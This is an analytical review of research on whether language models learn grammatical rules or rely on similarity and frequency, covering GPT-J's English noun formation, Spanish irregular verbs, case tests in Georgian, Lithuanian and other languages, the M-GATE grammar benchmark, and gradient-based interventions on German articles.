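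Hofmann and colleagues conclude that rules cannot account for all the nouns GPT-J forms, but the margins are small for such a strong conclusion. With 50 adjectives per ending, the similarity program's lead over the best version of the rule program is one or two adjectives, and on *-ive* its lead over one version was not statistically significant. The similarity program also disagreed with GPT-J on about 30% of the variable words, compared with about 50% for guessing. It uses only the form of a word, while GPT-J could also use meaning. The poor fit of this rule program is also weaker evidence against other kinds of rule.

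### Does GPT-J use rules for the regular endings?

GPT-J could still use a rule for *-ish* and similarity for *-ive*, as in the theory that people combine a rule with memory. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with real words and six more endings, including *-less* and *-al*. For 89.5% of the 48,995 adjectives, GPT-J preferred the noun that is more common in the Pile.

They then took adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the missing one. They compared nouns that occur up to ten times with nouns that occur more than a hundred times. They reasoned that if a rule produces the nouns, the frequency of a single noun should not matter, because a speaker with the rule does not need to store the noun. GPT-J preferred the existing noun more strongly when it was frequent, for all ten endings and with every prompt. Frequency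 mattered most for the endings with the most competition between *-ity* and *-ness*, and the degree of competition explained 75% of the variation in the effect. They concluded that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule.

This inference assumes that a model with a rule does not also store the regular forms. Training encourages a language model to store them, since it rewards predicting common words. If GPT-J had a rule for *-ish* and had also stored nouns such as *selfishness*, it would also prefer common nouns more strongly. The results are therefore evidence against a rule alone, but much weaker evidence against a rule combined with stored words.

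The link with competition may also come partly from how Hofmann and colleagues measured the increase, which was relative to GPT-J's preference with rare nouns. Even if frequency added the same amount everywhere, the relative increase would be smaller where that preference was already strong, as it was for the regular endings.

### Counting words or counting occurrences

Earlier studies had concluded that people extend a pattern according to how many different words share it, so that a thousand occurrences of *receptivity* support *-ity* no more than one does. GPT-J's choices appear to depend on how often words occur, so they should differ from people's. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers, and GPT-4, to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The table gives the share of adjectives on which each program or model agreed with the majority of the speakers.

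| Adjective ending | Similarity, each word once | Similarity, by occurrences | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 100% | 100% | 89% | 96% |
| *-ish* | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| *-ive* | 76% | 70% | 63% | 44% |
| *-ous* | 64% | 52% | 50% | 40% |

The program that counts each word once matched the speakers best, ahead of both language models. Hofmann and colleagues infer that language models lack a human ability to disregard how often a word occurs. They add that GPT-4 seems to depend on word frequency even more than GPT-J does.

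The speakers, however, hardly agreed with one another. Each adjective had 11 judgements, and in the supplement to a 2024 preprint of the study, Hofmann and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.10 for *-ive* and 0.05 for *-ous*, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The majority choice for many of these adjectives must have been close to random, so even a perfect model of an English speaker could not have matched it reliably. GPT-4's scores of 44% and 40% correspond to 22 and 20 adjectives out of 50, within the range expected from guessing.

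The evidence on whether GPT-4 generalises by rules or by similarity is also mixed. On *-ous*, it matched the similarity program on 80% of adjectives when the program counted every occurrence of a word, and on 64% when it counted each word once. On *-ive*, none of the programs matched it more than half the time.

A separate test supports the contrast between people and GPT-J. Hofmann and colleagues took 2,835 rare English words that people had rated for familiarity in an earlier study. People rated words with recognisable parts, such as *precancellation*, as more familiar than words without them, while GPT-J gave the words with parts slightly lower probabilities. In the full list of 19,320 words, frequency explained 37% of the variation in people's ratings and 75% of the variation in GPT-J's probabilities. But GPT-J is trained to match the probabilities of words in text, so a close match with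 frequency is expected and doesn't show that GPT-J ignores the parts of a word when it builds a new one.

### What carries over to inflection

Inflection usually has one right answer, whereas *-ity* and *-ness* are often both acceptable. A model that chooses between two acceptable endings by similarity may still apply a rule where the grammar allows only one form. Similarity also has limits in judgements about meaning. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) examined whether people could judge by analogy with familiar phrases, such as *counterfeit purse*, that a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. Analogy reproduced many of the judgements, but not all.

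The method and the reason for choosing variable words also apply to Finnish nouns. Researchers could train both programs on an open model's training text and then test the model on forms like *huoneetta*, where a rule based on the genitive and a comparison with similar-looking partitives give different case labels.

The difference between words and occurrences also bears on GPT-4-turbo's tendency to label abessives as partitives. Nearly every Finnish noun has both forms, so a count of possible forms hardly favours either case. The partitive's only advantage is that it is far more frequent in running text, so a model that follows occurrences would make this error. The error fits the similarity account, but nobody has run the test that would distinguish that account from a badly learned rule.

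Neural networks and people rely on different cues when they form German plurals. *Most German Speakers Ignore the Cue That Best Predicts Plural Class* reviews several generations of neural networks, including transformers, that learned to choose the plural ending by a noun's grammatical gender. One of the first general patterns they learned was that feminine nouns take *-en*. Gender predicts the ending very well, but most speakers don't use it when they inflect an unknown noun.

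### An irregular pattern in Spanish verbs

Some patterns in inflection have no basis in sound or meaning, which makes them a hard test for any learner. A few hundred Spanish verbs change their stem in an odd group of forms. The table shows the present tense of *poner*, "to put". The subjunctive is the set of forms Spanish uses after expressions of wish or doubt, among others.

| Person | Indicative | Subjunctive |
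|---|---|---|
| I | **pong**o | **pong**a |
| you | pones | **pong**as |
| he, she | pone | **pong**a |
| we | ponemos | **pong**amos |
| you (several) | ponéis | **pong**áis |
| they | ponen | **pong**an |

The changed stem, in bold, appears in all the subjunctive forms and in one indicative form, *pongo*. Linguists call this pattern L-shaped and disagree about whether speakers know the pattern itself or only the forms of each verb.

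In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five small transformers on such verbs. Unlike GPT-J, these networks learned only to inflect, and they read and wrote words one character at a time. Each network received two forms of a verb with their grammatical labels and had to produce a third. Two took the labels as part of an ordered sequence, while the other three ignored the labels' order, as a grammar does. Each training set contained 232 verbs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were L-shaped. The 10% sets are closest to real Spanish, where the share is about 7%.

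The networks learned the pattern from real verbs. After training on the 10% mix, the three networks that ignored label order got 68–70% of the forms of unseen verbs right, compared with 59% and 53% for the other two. They also treated *pongo*-type forms and the subjunctives as one group.

However, all five networks depended heavily on the mix of verbs in training. With 90% L-shaped verbs, they got only 24–29% of the forms of other verbs right, although those verbs follow the ordinary pattern of Spanish. A learner with a general rule of keeping the stem, plus a list of exceptions, should not lose the rule when exceptions become common. The networks followed whichever pattern most of the training verbs had. Every verb had the same weight in training, so this effect came from the number of different verbs with each pattern, not their frequency in text.

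Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues compared the networks' handling of invented verbs with the answers of 107 native speakers from a 2015 experiment. The speakers saw two forms of a verb whose stem varied, for example between *bus-* and *but-*, and had to supply a third. The next table shows how often the speakers and the networks trained on the 10% mix chose the stem that the L-shaped pattern requires.

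| | "I" form, indicative | Subjunctive forms |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | 37% | 27–29% |
| Three networks that ignore label order | 0–4% | 79–88% |
| Two networks that use label order | 47–50% | 47–50% |

All five networks scored higher overall than the speakers, who averaged 33%. But the speakers extended the changed stem most readily to the "I" form, the most frequent form that has it, while the three networks that had learned the pattern best put it in the subjunctive and almost never in the "I" form. The other two networks showed no preference. A higher score therefore did not make a network more like a Spanish speaker, and the speakers' low scores give only weak support to the idea that people have a productive rule for this pattern.

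The invented verbs alternate between consonants in ways that no real Spanish verb does, and Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues suggest that the networks failed because both the stems and the alternations were new. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the networks handled the same consonants well in the subjunctive. They behaved as if they followed a simpler cue, "use the changed stem in the subjunctive", which is right for all 12 present-tense forms of a verb like *poner* except *pongo*.

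## Choosing the right case in a sentence

A noun on its own can carry a case ending, but it has no role in a sentence for the ending to mark. Tests on single words can therefore show whether a model recognises or builds a form, but not whether it knows which case a sentence requires. Researchers usually test that with minimal pairs such as *he sees me* and *he sees I*, which measure how a model uses a case without requiring it to name the case.

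Only the relative probability of the correct and incorrect sentences matters. A correct sentence may be very improbable because it is long or contains a rare word, but the incorrect version shares these features, so their effects largely cancel out. A model can still choose correctly for a poor reason, for example because *me* often follows *sees* in its training text.

### Comparing words and comparing sentences

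Georgian is a demanding test because the subject's case depends on the tense of the verb. According to the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, only three other languages have the same system. These are the forms of "father" and "house" in three sentences:

| Tense | Subject | Object | Verb | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | mama (nominative) | sakhls (dative) | ashenebs | Father builds a house |
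| Past | mamam (ergative) | sakhli (nominative) | aashena | Father built a house |
| Perfect | mamas (dative) | sakhli (nominative) | aushenebia | Father has evidently built a house |

Some languages use the ergative case for the subject of a verb that has an object. The method in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (Gallagher and Heyer, 2026) would test the past-tense sentence by comparing the ergative *mamam* with both *mama* and *mamas*. The model is correct only if it ranks *mamam* above both, so guessing gives 33%, not the 50% expected with two choices.

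They made the comparison in two ways. At word level, they compared only the probabilities of the three forms in the blank, given the rest of the sentence. This suits models such as BERT, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides. GPT-type models, however, read from left to right, so they reach *mamam* before the verb that determines its case.

For those models, Gallagher and Heyer compared whole sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The following numbers are invented:

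| Subject | Probability of the subject | Of *sakhli* after it | Of *aashena* after both | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mama | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1 in 100 million |
| mamam | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 16 in 100 million |
| mamas | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.4 in 100 million |

The nominative *mama* is ten times as probable as the ergative *mamam* at the first word, as it should be if more Georgian sentences start with a nominative. But the past verb is much more probable after *mamam*, so the whole sentence with the ergative is 16 times as probable as the one with the nominative. In practice researchers add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because the products for long sentences are extremely small. The drawback of whole-sentence scores is that a wrong form also changes the probability of every later word, sometimes for reasons unrelated to case.

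### Seven models on Georgian

Gallagher and Heyer started with 3,013 Georgian sentences that linguists had annotated for grammar. They searched for patterns such as "verb with an ergative subject and a nominative object" and built 370 tests from the matches, in seven groups of 50 to 70. Few of the sentences had ergative subjects, so a native speaker helped create more.

The seven models are small, with 110 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and several use designs from 2018 to 2020. Five fill in blanks, and the table averages their word-level scores. The last column gives the sentence-level scores of mGPT-ka, the largest of the seven, which reads from left to right and had extra training on Georgian.

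| Case required | Role in the sentence | Five models, word level | mGPT-ka, sentence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| nominative | subject of a verb without an object | 85% | 97% |
| nominative | subject, present | 91% | 100% |
| nominative | object, past | 89% | 98% |
| nominative | object, perfect | 90% | 100% |
| dative | object, present | 48% | 100% |
| dative | subject, perfect | 50% | 78% |
| ergative | subject, past | 24% | 84% |

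The averages by case are 88.6% for the nominative, 48.8% for the dative and 24.4% for the ergative. The five models chose the ergative correctly less often than they would have by guessing.

At sentence level, the seven models averaged 67.3%, 32.3% and 27.1%. Without mGPT-ka, the last two averages fall to about 23% and 18%. The scoring method had a large effect on some models' results. HPLT-BERT-ka, which was trained only on Georgian, chose the nominative subject in all the present-tense sentences at word level but in only 54% at sentence level. It was trained to fill in blanks, not to score a sentence one word at a time, so its word-level scores are the better guide.

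### Does a preference for the commonest case explain the order?

The models scored higher on more common cases. In the annotated collection, the nominative occurs 11,438 times, the dative 10,034 times and the ergative 475 times. When the models made errors, they also usually chose the more common case. When a model failed on a dative, it preferred the nominative 83% of the time, and when it failed on an ergative, 74% of the time. When it wrongly rejected a nominative, it ranked the dative above the ergative 79% of the time.

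Frequency alone does not explain the size of the gaps, though. The dative is nearly as common as the nominative, yet the models did far worse on it. One possible reason is that the dative's total includes other uses, so the case may be rare on subjects and direct objects. If so, the relevant frequency is how often a case appears in a particular role.

A model that always chose the most common case would score zero on the other two, and most of these models did better than that. A model that didn't use the rest of the sentence would choose the ergative about equally often in the present and in the past. HPLT-BERT-ka chose the ergative for 40% of the past-tense subjects but for none of the present-tense ones, where it always correctly chose the nominative, so it must have used something in the rest of the sentence. The multilingual version of BERT chose the ergative for 8% of the past-tense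 subjects and at most 8% of the present-tense ones, so its choice of case for subjects shows no sign of depending on the tense.

HPLT-BERT-ka may not have used the verb. In the past sentence, the object *sakhli* is in the nominative, and a model could learn that a second noun beside a nominative usually takes a different case. That cue rules out *mama* but doesn't distinguish *mamam* from *mamas*, because the object is also nominative in the perfect.

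The results for mGPT-ka show that a language model can learn most of the system, including its rarest case. mGPT-ka scored 84% on ergative subjects and 78% on dative subjects, despite the ergative being rarer, but the difference is only three sentences out of 50. Gallagher and Heyer acknowledge that the test sentences may have been in its training text, so its high scores are weaker evidence that it learned a rule than the other models' low scores are that they have gaps in their knowledge.

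They found no significant correlation between the scores and the number of tokens in the tested word or the sentence. That fits the Arabic results, where the way tokenizers split words explained little about models' accuracy. Ergative languages are not uniformly hard for models either. Gallagher and Heyer cite a 2025 study by Kryvosheieva and Levy in which multilingual models did better on the ergative system of Hindi than on noun classes in Swahili or verb agreement in Basque, in line with how well their training data represented each language.

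### A second noun between the subject and the verb

To find out whether a model follows the grammar or a neighbouring word, a tester can write sentences where the two give different answers, usually by inserting a phrase between the subject and the verb. In *the key is rusty*, the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so a rule ("agree with the subject") and a cue ("agree with the nearest noun") both give *is*. In *the key to the cabinets is rusty*, the rule still gives *is*, but the cue gives *are*.

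People sometimes make this error too. Psychologists call it agreement attraction, and in several languages it depends on case. English speakers are more likely to write a wrong plural verb after *the statue in the elf's gardens* than after *the statue in the elves' garden*. Both phrases contain a plural noun that is not the subject, but *gardens* has a form that a subject could take, whereas *elves'* can only mark an owner. On one theory, a reader who sees a plural verb searches memory for a plural subject and may retrieve the wrong noun because of syncretism.

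Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, tested whether models make the same confusions in English, German, Russian and Turkish. They used small GPT-2-type models, a design from 2019, and measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. A wrong plural verb normally has high surprisal. If a nearby plural noun lowers it, the noun has made the error more acceptable to the model. The table shows how much the verb's surprisal changed when the second noun became plural.

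| Language | Case form ambiguous | Case form unambiguous | Effect of the ambiguity on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.01 | −0.54 | more errors |
| German | −0.60 | −0.66 | more errors |
| Russian | −0.54 | −0.04 | more errors |
| Turkish | −0.59 | −0.69 | no clear effect |

The English results fit the human pattern well. The German results do not, although Turk and Neu count them as a match. In a 2003 experiment, Germans made more errors after *gegen die Demonstrationen* ("against the demonstrations"), where *die* could also mark a subject, than after *zu den Demonstrationen* ("on the demonstrations"), where *den* could not. The German model was misled about equally in both cases. The Turkish figures agree with the human results, but vary so much from sentence to sentence that a real difference could go undetected. The Turkish test also differs in design, because the ambiguous ending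 is on the subject itself.

Russian has a second kind of look-alike, in which the genitive singular *večerinki* ("of a party") is identical to the nominative plural ("parties"), while the genitive plural is *večerinok*. In a 2018 study by Slioussar, Russian speakers made more agreement errors after *komnata dlja večerinki* ("the room for a party") than after *komnata dlja večerinok* ("the room for parties"). The singular noun misled them because it looked like a plural subject. If the model had made the same confusion, the surprisal of the wrong verb would have been higher after *večerinok* than after *večerinki*. It was 0.04 lower, which is practically no difference.

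Turk and Neu suggest that the models are less sensitive than people to resemblances between forms that share no grammatical feature, or that they rely more on the sentence to determine the case. Either explanation would make the Russian model seem to follow the grammar more closely than the speakers do. But a model could also rule out the nominative using only the word before *večerinki*, because the preposition *dlja* ("for") takes the genitive. The Finnish test, in which abessives looked like partitives, had no such cue because each word stood alone.

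These errors are also a matter of degree. Turk and Neu's statistical model for English estimates that the wrong verb was 5.4 units more surprising to the language model than the right one when the second noun was singular, and 3.6 units more surprising when it was an ambiguous plural. If the language model had agreed only with the nearest noun, it would have preferred the wrong verb, and if it had applied only a strict rule, the second noun would have made no difference. It behaved as if the subject had the most influence and the nearby noun had some. People show the same pattern, so this kind of error is not evidence that a model lacks a rule that speakers have.

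### Lithuanian and the errors of newspapers

The Georgian tests use ordinary sentences, with two of the three case forms swapped in as errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Lithuanian Grammatical Cases* (Jakubauskaitė and Alhama, 2026) began instead with errors that people make. Of its 305 pairs, 174 come from a list of major language errors published by the State Commission of the Lithuanian Language, based on newspapers and other press. Another 49 come from other websites and three from a text collection. Jakubauskaitė and Alhama wrote the other 79 with the help of ChatGPT. Its suggestions were often invalid, so a native speaker checked and corrected them all.

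One pair contains two Lithuanian versions of "Stray dogs appeared in the city". With this verb, Lithuanian requires the genitive for an indefinite number of things, so *Mieste atsirado valkataujančių šunų* is correct and *Mieste atsirado valkataujantys šunys*, which uses the nominative, is not. The incorrect version looks like a normal sentence with a nominative subject.

Jakubauskaitė and Alhama tested three families of open models, each in several sizes, before and after training to follow instructions. Each pair has two sentences, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows overall scores and two types of error. After a negated verb, the object must change from the accusative to the genitive, as in *mačiau katę* ("I saw a cat") and *nemačiau katės* ("I did not see a cat"). In direct address, a name must be in the vocative, so someone calling Jonas says *Jonai*.

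| Model family | Languages | Overall accuracy | Genitive after negation (10 pairs) | Vocative in direct address (11 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology, 7B and 13B | Lithuanian | 80–85% | 100% | 55–82% |
| EuroLLM, 1.7B to 22B | 24 European languages | 77–81% | 50–90% | 9–36% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 30B | 119 languages and dialects | 66–73% | 10–70% | 9–36% |

The model built for Lithuanian beat multilingual models three times its size. Its advantage is clearest on the two types of error in the table. The change of case after a negation follows a regular rule, and all four versions of the Neurotechnology model got every pair right. However, there were only ten pairs, and the negative prefix *ne-* on the verb is an easy cue.

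The multilingual models did much worse than guessing on direct address, preferring the nominative in at least seven of the 11 pairs. Jakubauskaitė and Alhama suggest this is because the vocative is rare and has the same form as the nominative in many other languages. As in Georgian, the models defaulted to the most common case. Here they probably learned to do so from languages in which the two forms are the same.

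Jakubauskaitė and Alhama averaged the surprisal over the tokens of each sentence, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Suppose a correct sentence has ten tokens with a total surprisal of 30, and an incorrect one has 12 tokens with a total of 33. The correct sentence is more probable, but the incorrect one scores better because its average surprisal is lower, 2.75 against 3. Averaging can therefore favor a case form merely because the tokenizer splits it into more pieces that are easy to predict.

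The origin of the errors also matters. If journalists often write the nominative where the Commission requires the genitive, a model that has learned Lithuanian from their articles should assign the nominative a high probability. Its mistake would then show a departure from the official standard but would be weak evidence of whether it had learned a rule. This may partly explain why the average score was only 74%, while models averaged 94% on the Lithuanian part of MultiBLiMP, a 2025 test of subject-verb agreement in 101 languages. The models may also have been trained on the Commission's public list, which gives the corrections.

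In *Evaluating The Syntactic Knowledge of Language Models on Lithuanian*, a thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Jakubauskaitė (2026) extended the work to compare models with speakers as well as with the standard. Jakubauskaitė tested 78 models on 31 grammatical phenomena and 64 types of error, and asked native speakers to rate the sentences. If speakers also accept a sentence that the Commission rejects, a model's preference for it reflects how people use the language. Models trained for Lithuanian again did best. Larger models were generally more accurate, a pattern that was not consistent in the earlier test of fewer models.

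### Current large models and M-GATE

None of these studies covers the strongest commercial models, whose developers generally do not let outsiders see the probability a model assigns to a whole given sentence. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) instead gave models one sentence at a time and asked whether it had any grammar or spelling issues, requiring a yes or no answer. They ran this test from March to July 2026 on 53 models in 30 languages, with 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences in each language.

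Professional linguists wrote the sentences, and some of the errors concern case. One Finnish example is *Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen* ("We were supposed to go to Thailand"), where the illative should be *Thaimaahan*. Longer words that end in a long vowel usually take *-seen*, as in *vapaa* ("free") and *vapaaseen*. But *Thaimaa* is a compound ending in *maa* ("land"), whose illative is *maahan*, so forming the illative by resemblance to *vapaa* rather than from the word's structure gives the wrong form. Three of five models the linguists used for trials accepted it.

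In a Czech example, the verb *vyvarovat se* ("to avoid") requires the genitive, but the sentence uses the dative, which is correct with the near-synonym *vyhnout se*. Three of the five models accepted the incorrect sentence too.

Burkert and colleagues scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78% of the incorrect sentences and accepted 58% of the correct ones, so 68% of its answers were right. Its coefficient was about 0.36, the best result in the test. The table also shows scores on an easier set of 541 sentences from all 30 languages.

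| Model | Hard sentences, all languages | Hard sentences, Finnish | Easier sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −0.16 | −0.37 | 0.68 |

The low scores on the hard sentences partly reflect how Burkert and colleagues chose them. A linguist could submit a sentence only if at least two of the five trial models misjudged it, and the final set kept the hardest ones. This explains how GPT-5.4 could be wrong more often than right. The easier set has the opposite bias because it includes only sentences that misled at most one of the five models, although Burkert and colleagues describe its errors as typical. A fair sample of Finnish errors would probably produce scores between those of the two sets.

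Reasoning made a large difference in Finnish, where GPT-5.5 scored −0.15 without it and 0.30 with the highest setting. This fits the idea that the model's quick judgement depends on how familiar a form looks, and that working through the word can correct it. But reasoning lowered the scores of a few other models across all languages.

Most models erred by accepting bad sentences, and on average they flagged only 44% of the grammatical errors. Burkert and colleagues suggest that many of these errors are common in native speakers' writing, so models trained on that writing treat them as normal. The Lithuanian list has the same problem.

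M-GATE does not separate case errors from others. The linguists were not given fixed categories to write for, and Burkert and colleagues report grammar scores by language but not by type of error. The Finnish score therefore combines case errors with whatever other errors the linguists got the models to make. Outsiders cannot sort the sentences themselves, because Burkert and colleagues keep the test private to prevent contamination and release only ten to twenty unused examples per language.

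## Inside the model: German articles and grammatical number

A model that uses a grammatical rule and one that relies on good cues can give the same answer on every test sentence, but they should differ internally. A model with a rule for case would compute the case in one way and use the result wherever the grammar requires it, while a model with a collection of cues would have separate mechanisms for different words or contexts. Researchers with access to an open model can look for this difference in its parameters, which stay fixed after training, and in its activations, the values it computes using those parameters each time it processes a text.

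### Information that is present and information that is used

The older method is probing. A researcher runs many sentences through a model, records the activations at each noun, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the noun's case from them. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about case. Drechsel and colleagues review earlier probing work, which often found information about case, gender and number in multilingual models. German case was among the harder categories to recover, because German marks it mainly on the article and rarely on the noun.

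A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Activations also carry traces of neighbouring words, and a probe could predict case from those even if the model never computes it. To show that the model uses case information, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

*Patching* is the most direct way to do this. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) applies it to pairs of prompts that differ only in the subject pronoun and so need different verb endings. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs it again on one of them, replacing a single component's output with its output from the other prompt. If the prediction shifts towards the other prompt's ending, that component carries information that affects the choice of ending.

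### Six articles for twelve combinations

Drechsel and colleagues intervene on parameters instead of activations. In the singular, the German word for "the" depends on the gender of the noun and on its case:

| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| nominative | der | das | die |
| accusative | den | das | die |
| dative | dem | dem | der |
| genitive | des | des | der |

In German, twelve combinations of gender and case share six singular definite articles. *Der* covers three combinations, *den* covers one, and the others cover two each. For example, *der* is masculine nominative in *der Hund* ("the dog", as subject) but feminine dative in *mit der Katze* ("with the cat"). Drechsel and colleagues' rule-encoding hypothesis is that a model chooses the article from gender and case, while their memorisation hypothesis is that it has only learned to associate each article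 with neighbouring words.

### Turning a swapped article into an update

The method relies on gradients, which developers also use to train models. When a model predicts a word, the gradient shows how much the error would grow with a slight increase in each parameter separately. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the error.

Drechsel and colleagues hide the article in a sentence such as *Der Hund schläft* ("The dog is sleeping") and compute two gradients. The first, ∇F, treats the correct *der* as the answer, and the second, ∇A, treats *die* as the answer. They then subtract:

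∇Δ = ∇F − ∇A

Whatever the two gradients have in common cancels, which leaves mostly what separates *der* from *die* in that sentence. The result is still enormous, with one number for each of the 109 million parameters of the smallest model. A small network therefore compresses the gradient into a single number *h* and expands it again:

h = tanh(w_e · ∇A + b_e)

∇Δ ≈ h × w_d + b_d

The first line multiplies every entry of ∇A by a learned weight, adds up the products and maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1. The second line multiplies *h* by *w_d*, a list with one entry for each parameter. Training adjusts the weights so that the second line reproduces ∇Δ as closely as possible. The input, ∇A, is the gradient for the wrong article because the models predict German articles so confidently that the gradient for the right one is often close to zero.

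For the swap between masculine and feminine nominatives, *h* should come out near 1 when the correct article is *der* and near −1 when it is *die*. For the ten remaining combinations, the researchers use the correct article in both roles, so that ∇Δ is zero and *h* should be too. They can then use *w_d* to change the model:

new parameters = old parameters + α × (h × w_d + b_d)

One sign of *h* makes *die* more probable and *der* less probable, and the other does the reverse. The setting α controls the size of the change. Among the changes that kept at least 99% of the model's score on German text without articles, Drechsel and colleagues chose the one that most increased the target article's probability.

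Drechsel and Herbold (2025) developed the method in *GRADIEND* to change how strongly models link names such as *Alice* to *she* or *he*.

### How far the updates reached

Suppose an update learned from nominative sentences makes a model replace *der* with *die*. If the model chooses articles by rule, the change should affect only masculine nominatives, or spread to combinations with a related gender or case. Drechsel and colleagues call it spillover when the change also affects feminine datives and genitives, which share the article *der* with the masculine nominative but not its gender or case.

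They looked for spillover in three ways. First, they ran the small network on gradients from combinations outside its training pair. In the models that fill in blanks, the network often gave *der*–*die* swaps in other cases the same sign of *h* as the swap it had learned. Second, they applied each update and measured how the articles' probabilities changed. Third, they took the 1,000 parameters with the largest entries in *w_d* for each update and counted how many two updates shared.

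The table shows the second and third measurements. The middle columns give the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of *die* where *der* is correct, using the update from nominative sentences. The overlap columns give the highest share of the 1,000 parameters that any two updates had in common. One column is for the five updates that swap *der* and *die*, and the other is for a control group of four updates between combinations with four different articles.

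| Model | Parameters | Masculine nominative (trained) | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Overlap, *der*–*die* | Overlap, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 109 million | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 73% | 27% |
| GermanGPT-2 | 124 million | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 91% | 52% |
| EuroBERT | 212 million | 7.36 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 84% | 51% |
| GBERT | 336 million | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 77% | 28% |
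| ModernGBERT | 1.1 billion | 10.67 | 7.28 | 3.09 | 87% | 28% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 3.2 billion | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 92% | 48% |

All six models show some spillover. All the changes in the table are statistically significant, but most are tiny, partly because of the 99% limit. Spillover varies widely between models. In ModernGBERT, the probability of *die* rose two thirds as much in feminine datives as in masculine nominatives, where the increase was intended. In EuroBERT, it rose a fifteenth as much, which is closer to what a rule would predict.

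The overlap between the updates' most important parameters is more uniform. Averaged over the six models, it reached 84% for the *der*–*die* updates and 39% for the control updates. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models do not follow a strict rule for the articles and rely at least partly on memorised associations. They describe the overall pattern as a mixture of structured generalisation and effects tied to particular articles.

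### Could a rule produce the same results?

Even a model that computes gender and case by rule must still produce the word *der*. In that model, the computations for the three uses of *der* converge in the last layers, where the activations must take a form that leads to that word. An update that makes *der* less probable could change those layers, which come after the rule is applied. It would then affect all three uses, and updates for the same pair of articles would change many of the same parameters.

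The method itself makes this more likely. For masculine sentences, ∇Δ is the gradient for *der* minus the gradient for *die*, and *h* is 1. For feminine ones, it is the gradient for *die* minus the gradient for *der*, and *h* is −1. The single list *w_d* that best fits both is roughly the average of *der* minus *die* over all the nominative sentences, whatever the noun's gender. The update therefore amounts to making *der* less likely and *die* more likely. The zeros for the ten other combinations do not prevent spillover, because they only train the small network to output no change when it receives a gradient from one of those combinations. Nothing in its training penalises the finished update for altering other sentences.

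Drechsel and Herbold anticipated part of the problem and prevented their method from changing the prediction head, the final layer that turns activations into word probabilities. But the layers just before the head still have to prepare the same word. The method could also change the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and models such as BERT and GPT-2 use the same vectors to score words at the output.

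They trained the method on *she* and *he* and then tested it on pairs such as *woman* and *man*. The learned direction carried over in three of the models, but in RoBERTa it seemed specific to *she* and *he*.

The control group does not rule out the shared output as an explanation for the overlap. Its updates involve different pairs of articles, so they would overlap less than the *der*–*die* updates whether the model used a rule or memory. The 39% overlap is also far above chance, since two random selections of 1,000 parameters from GermanBERT's 109 million would almost never share even one. Some of the shared parameters may belong to a general mechanism for gender or case, and others may matter for predicting any article.

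A better test would separate the grammatical category from the word. The masculine dative appears in *dem Hund* ("the dog"), but also in *einem Hund* ("a dog") and *diesem Hund* ("this dog"). If an update learned from *der* and *dem* changed a model's representation of the dative, it should also make *einem* and *diesem* more probable, whereas an update that changed only the definite articles should not. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes another useful check, a control that keeps the test sentences but replaces the target words with arbitrary ones. This helps distinguish methods that identify a grammatical mechanism from those that only fit particular words.

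Memorisation also doesn't easily explain spillover. If a model had stored *der Hund* and *mit der Katze* as unrelated facts, an update learned from the first should have little effect on the second. Spillover suggests that the two uses share something, which could be a loose cue or simply the output word *der*.

### Noisy labels and small models

Drechsel and colleagues found their sentences with spaCy, a program that labels gender and case automatically. When they checked 20 texts for each of the twelve combinations by hand, 83% of the labels were right. The errors matter most when they move a sentence from one combination to another, because two updates are then trained partly on the same kind of sentence, which alone makes them overlap.

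Mislabelling was rare with *der*. Of 73 hidden articles labelled as one of its three uses, four belonged to another of the three and six were not singular articles. These errors are too few to explain overlaps of 73–92%. Errors were more common with *des*, where 10 of 43 articles had the wrong gender. The overlap between the masculine and neuter versions of the updates that involve *des* is therefore weaker evidence.

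The small size of the models is a more serious limitation. The largest has 3.2 billion parameters, far fewer than the commercial models of 2026. Drechsel and colleagues note a tentative trend towards less spillover in larger models, but it rests mainly on LLaMA, which they had to test differently. LLaMA and GermanGPT-2 process text from left to right, so they reach the article before the noun that determines its gender. The researchers therefore added a small classifier that predicts the article from the model's activations over the next few tokens. They describe its accuracy as not especially good for a choice between six words, and they suspect that it caused some of the deviations in these two models.

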